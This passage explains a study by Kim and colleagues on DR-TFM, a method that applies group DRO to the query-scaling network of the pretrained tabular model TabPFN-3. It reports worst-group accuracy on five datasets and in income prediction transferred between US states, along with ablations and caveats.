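Reweighting groups made a much larger difference on the same five datasets. GEORGE, a method from 2020 that needs no group labels, trains an ordinary network, clusters its internal representations separately for each label, and then trains a new network with group DRO on the clusters. Its average worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, 18 points above ERM, and its mean group accuracy was also slightly higher. When Kim and colleagues gave group DRO the true groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8%.

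Their own method, DR-TFM, applies group DRO to a pretrained tabular model. TabPFN-3 predicts the label of a new row by comparing it with labelled rows from the training set, called the context. Each context row $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and the new row has a query vector $u$. The model gives row $i$ the attention weight

$$a_i = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot (u \odot s(u))}}{\sum_j e^{k_j \cdot (u \odot s(u))}},$$

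where $s(u)$ rescales each coordinate of the query and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. The predicted probability of a label is the total attention on context rows with that label. DR-TFM changes only the small network that computes $s(u)$, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model:

1. Compute the pretrained model's representation of every training row, and cluster the rows separately for each label.
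2. Put 70% of the rows into the context and use the other 30% to measure the loss.
3. Raise the weights of the clusters with high average loss, as in group DRO, and update the scaling network to lower the weighted loss.
4. Repeat step 3, and keep the version with the best worst-cluster accuracy on validation data.

On the earlier simulated data with two large and two small groups, a typical row from a small group put 23% of its attention on context rows from its own group before adaptation and 56% afterwards. For the large groups, the share fell from 97% to 64%.

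On the five datasets, DR-TFM raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% for the unadapted model to 72.6%, and mean group accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. With the true groups, worst-group accuracy was 73.7%, so the estimated groups were almost as useful as known ones on these datasets. The procedure took 24 seconds per result on average. The same approach raised the average worst-group accuracy of four other pretrained tabular models by 15 to 22 points.

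Kim and colleagues trained five different parts of TabPFN-3 with both objectives. Group DRO was at least 20 points better every time, so the scaling network is not the main source of the gain.

| Part of the model trained | Share of parameters | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added input layer | 0.06% to 0.16% | 45.5% | 66.6% |
| Encoder | 99.2% | 48.4% | 68.9% |
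| Whole model | about 100% | 48.0% | 69.0% |
| Decoder | 0.8% | 48.7% | 71.9% |
| Query scaling | 0.016% | 47.3% | 72.6% |

Part of this gain may come from correcting an imbalance between labels. Each cluster contains only one label, so equalising the clusters also stops the model from favouring the more common label. Class-weighted fine-tuning should have a similar effect, but it reached a worst-group accuracy of only 48.4%, so label rebalancing alone is unlikely to explain the gain. However, no baseline tests the simpler fix of lowering the probability at which the model predicts the rarer label. One baseline, DistPFN, adjusts the probabilities to match the label proportions in the test data, but here these are close to the training proportions, so the adjustment is small.

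Kim and colleagues also selected models differently, keeping the ERM network with the best validation accuracy but choosing the group methods by performance on the worst estimated or known group. Both of their published scores weight the groups equally, so they do not measure how much accuracy the methods lose on the original mixture. That loss could be considerable on data like Shoppers, where most people buy nothing.

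The results also depend on the number of clusters. Two clusters per label were selected on every dataset using a standard clustering score, without group labels. With eight clusters per label, DR-TFM's worst-group accuracy fell to 61.4%. GEORGE was more sensitive in the same experiment, and its accuracy dropped from 63.8% with two clusters to 44.0% with four, slightly below the ERM network.

### From one American state to another

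Kim and colleagues also trained models to predict income in one state and tested them in another, so the test data came from a different population. The groups were defined by race or sex together with the income label. The table gives worst-group accuracy for transfers between Arizona (AZ), Massachusetts (MA) and Michigan (MI), again averaged over three seeds.

| Method | AZ to MA | MA to MI | MI to AZ | Average |
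|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ordinary network | 60.2% | 71.3% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| GEORGE | 61.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| TabPFN-3, pretrained | 61.6% | 71.9% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| DR-TFM, estimated groups | 69.7% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| DR-TFM, several sources | 73.8% | 70.5% | 71.4% | 71.9% |

GEORGE's 18-point advantage over ERM on the five datasets almost disappeared, and its mean group accuracy was 3.6 points lower than ERM's. DR-TFM with estimated groups still improved on the unadapted model, but by 4 points instead of 25. The gain was smaller partly because the unadapted model's worst-group accuracy in these transfers was already 16 points higher than on the five datasets.

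Robust adaptation hurt performance when the model was trained in Massachusetts. DR-TFM with estimated groups was 5.4 points worse than the unadapted model when tested in Michigan and 6.1 points worse when tested in Massachusetts. The unadapted model already had few weak groups in Massachusetts, where its worst-group accuracy was only 6 points below its mean, compared with 18 points in Arizona. Kim and colleagues suggest that the estimated groups did not match the groups in the evaluation, because the method's performance in the transfer to Michigan recovered when it used the true groups.

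The last row of the table is a version of DR-TFM with a different uncertainty set. It divides the context rows into clusters, and the pretrained model predicts each label from one cluster at a time. The second player then chooses how to mix these predictions into a new target label for every row. This version can therefore change the label for a given input, which ordinary reweighting cannot do when each input occurs only once. It was better than the version with estimated groups in all three transfers but 3 points worse on the five same-source datasets. Since shifts between states mostly change the relation between inputs and labels, the ability to change labels may explain its advantage in the transfers, although Kim and colleagues did not test this directly.

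In this version, the second player can also move each row's representation by a small distance. This seems to contribute little, since worst-group validation accuracy on Adult was about 70.4% for every distance tested, including zero.

When Kim and colleagues adapted the four other pretrained models with estimated groups, worst-group accuracy in the transfers rose by 2.2 to 7.2 points. Mean group accuracy also rose, by 0.1 to 1.4 points, so any losses in other groups did not outweigh the gains. Three transfers on one prediction task are a narrow basis for a general claim, but they are the strongest evidence here that group reweighting can help on a new population.

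All these comparisons test models on stored data, so they cannot reproduce the feedback in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, where users who get bad results leave and so change the next round of training data. Testing whether robust training prevents this feedback in live use would require following the same users over several rounds of retraining.
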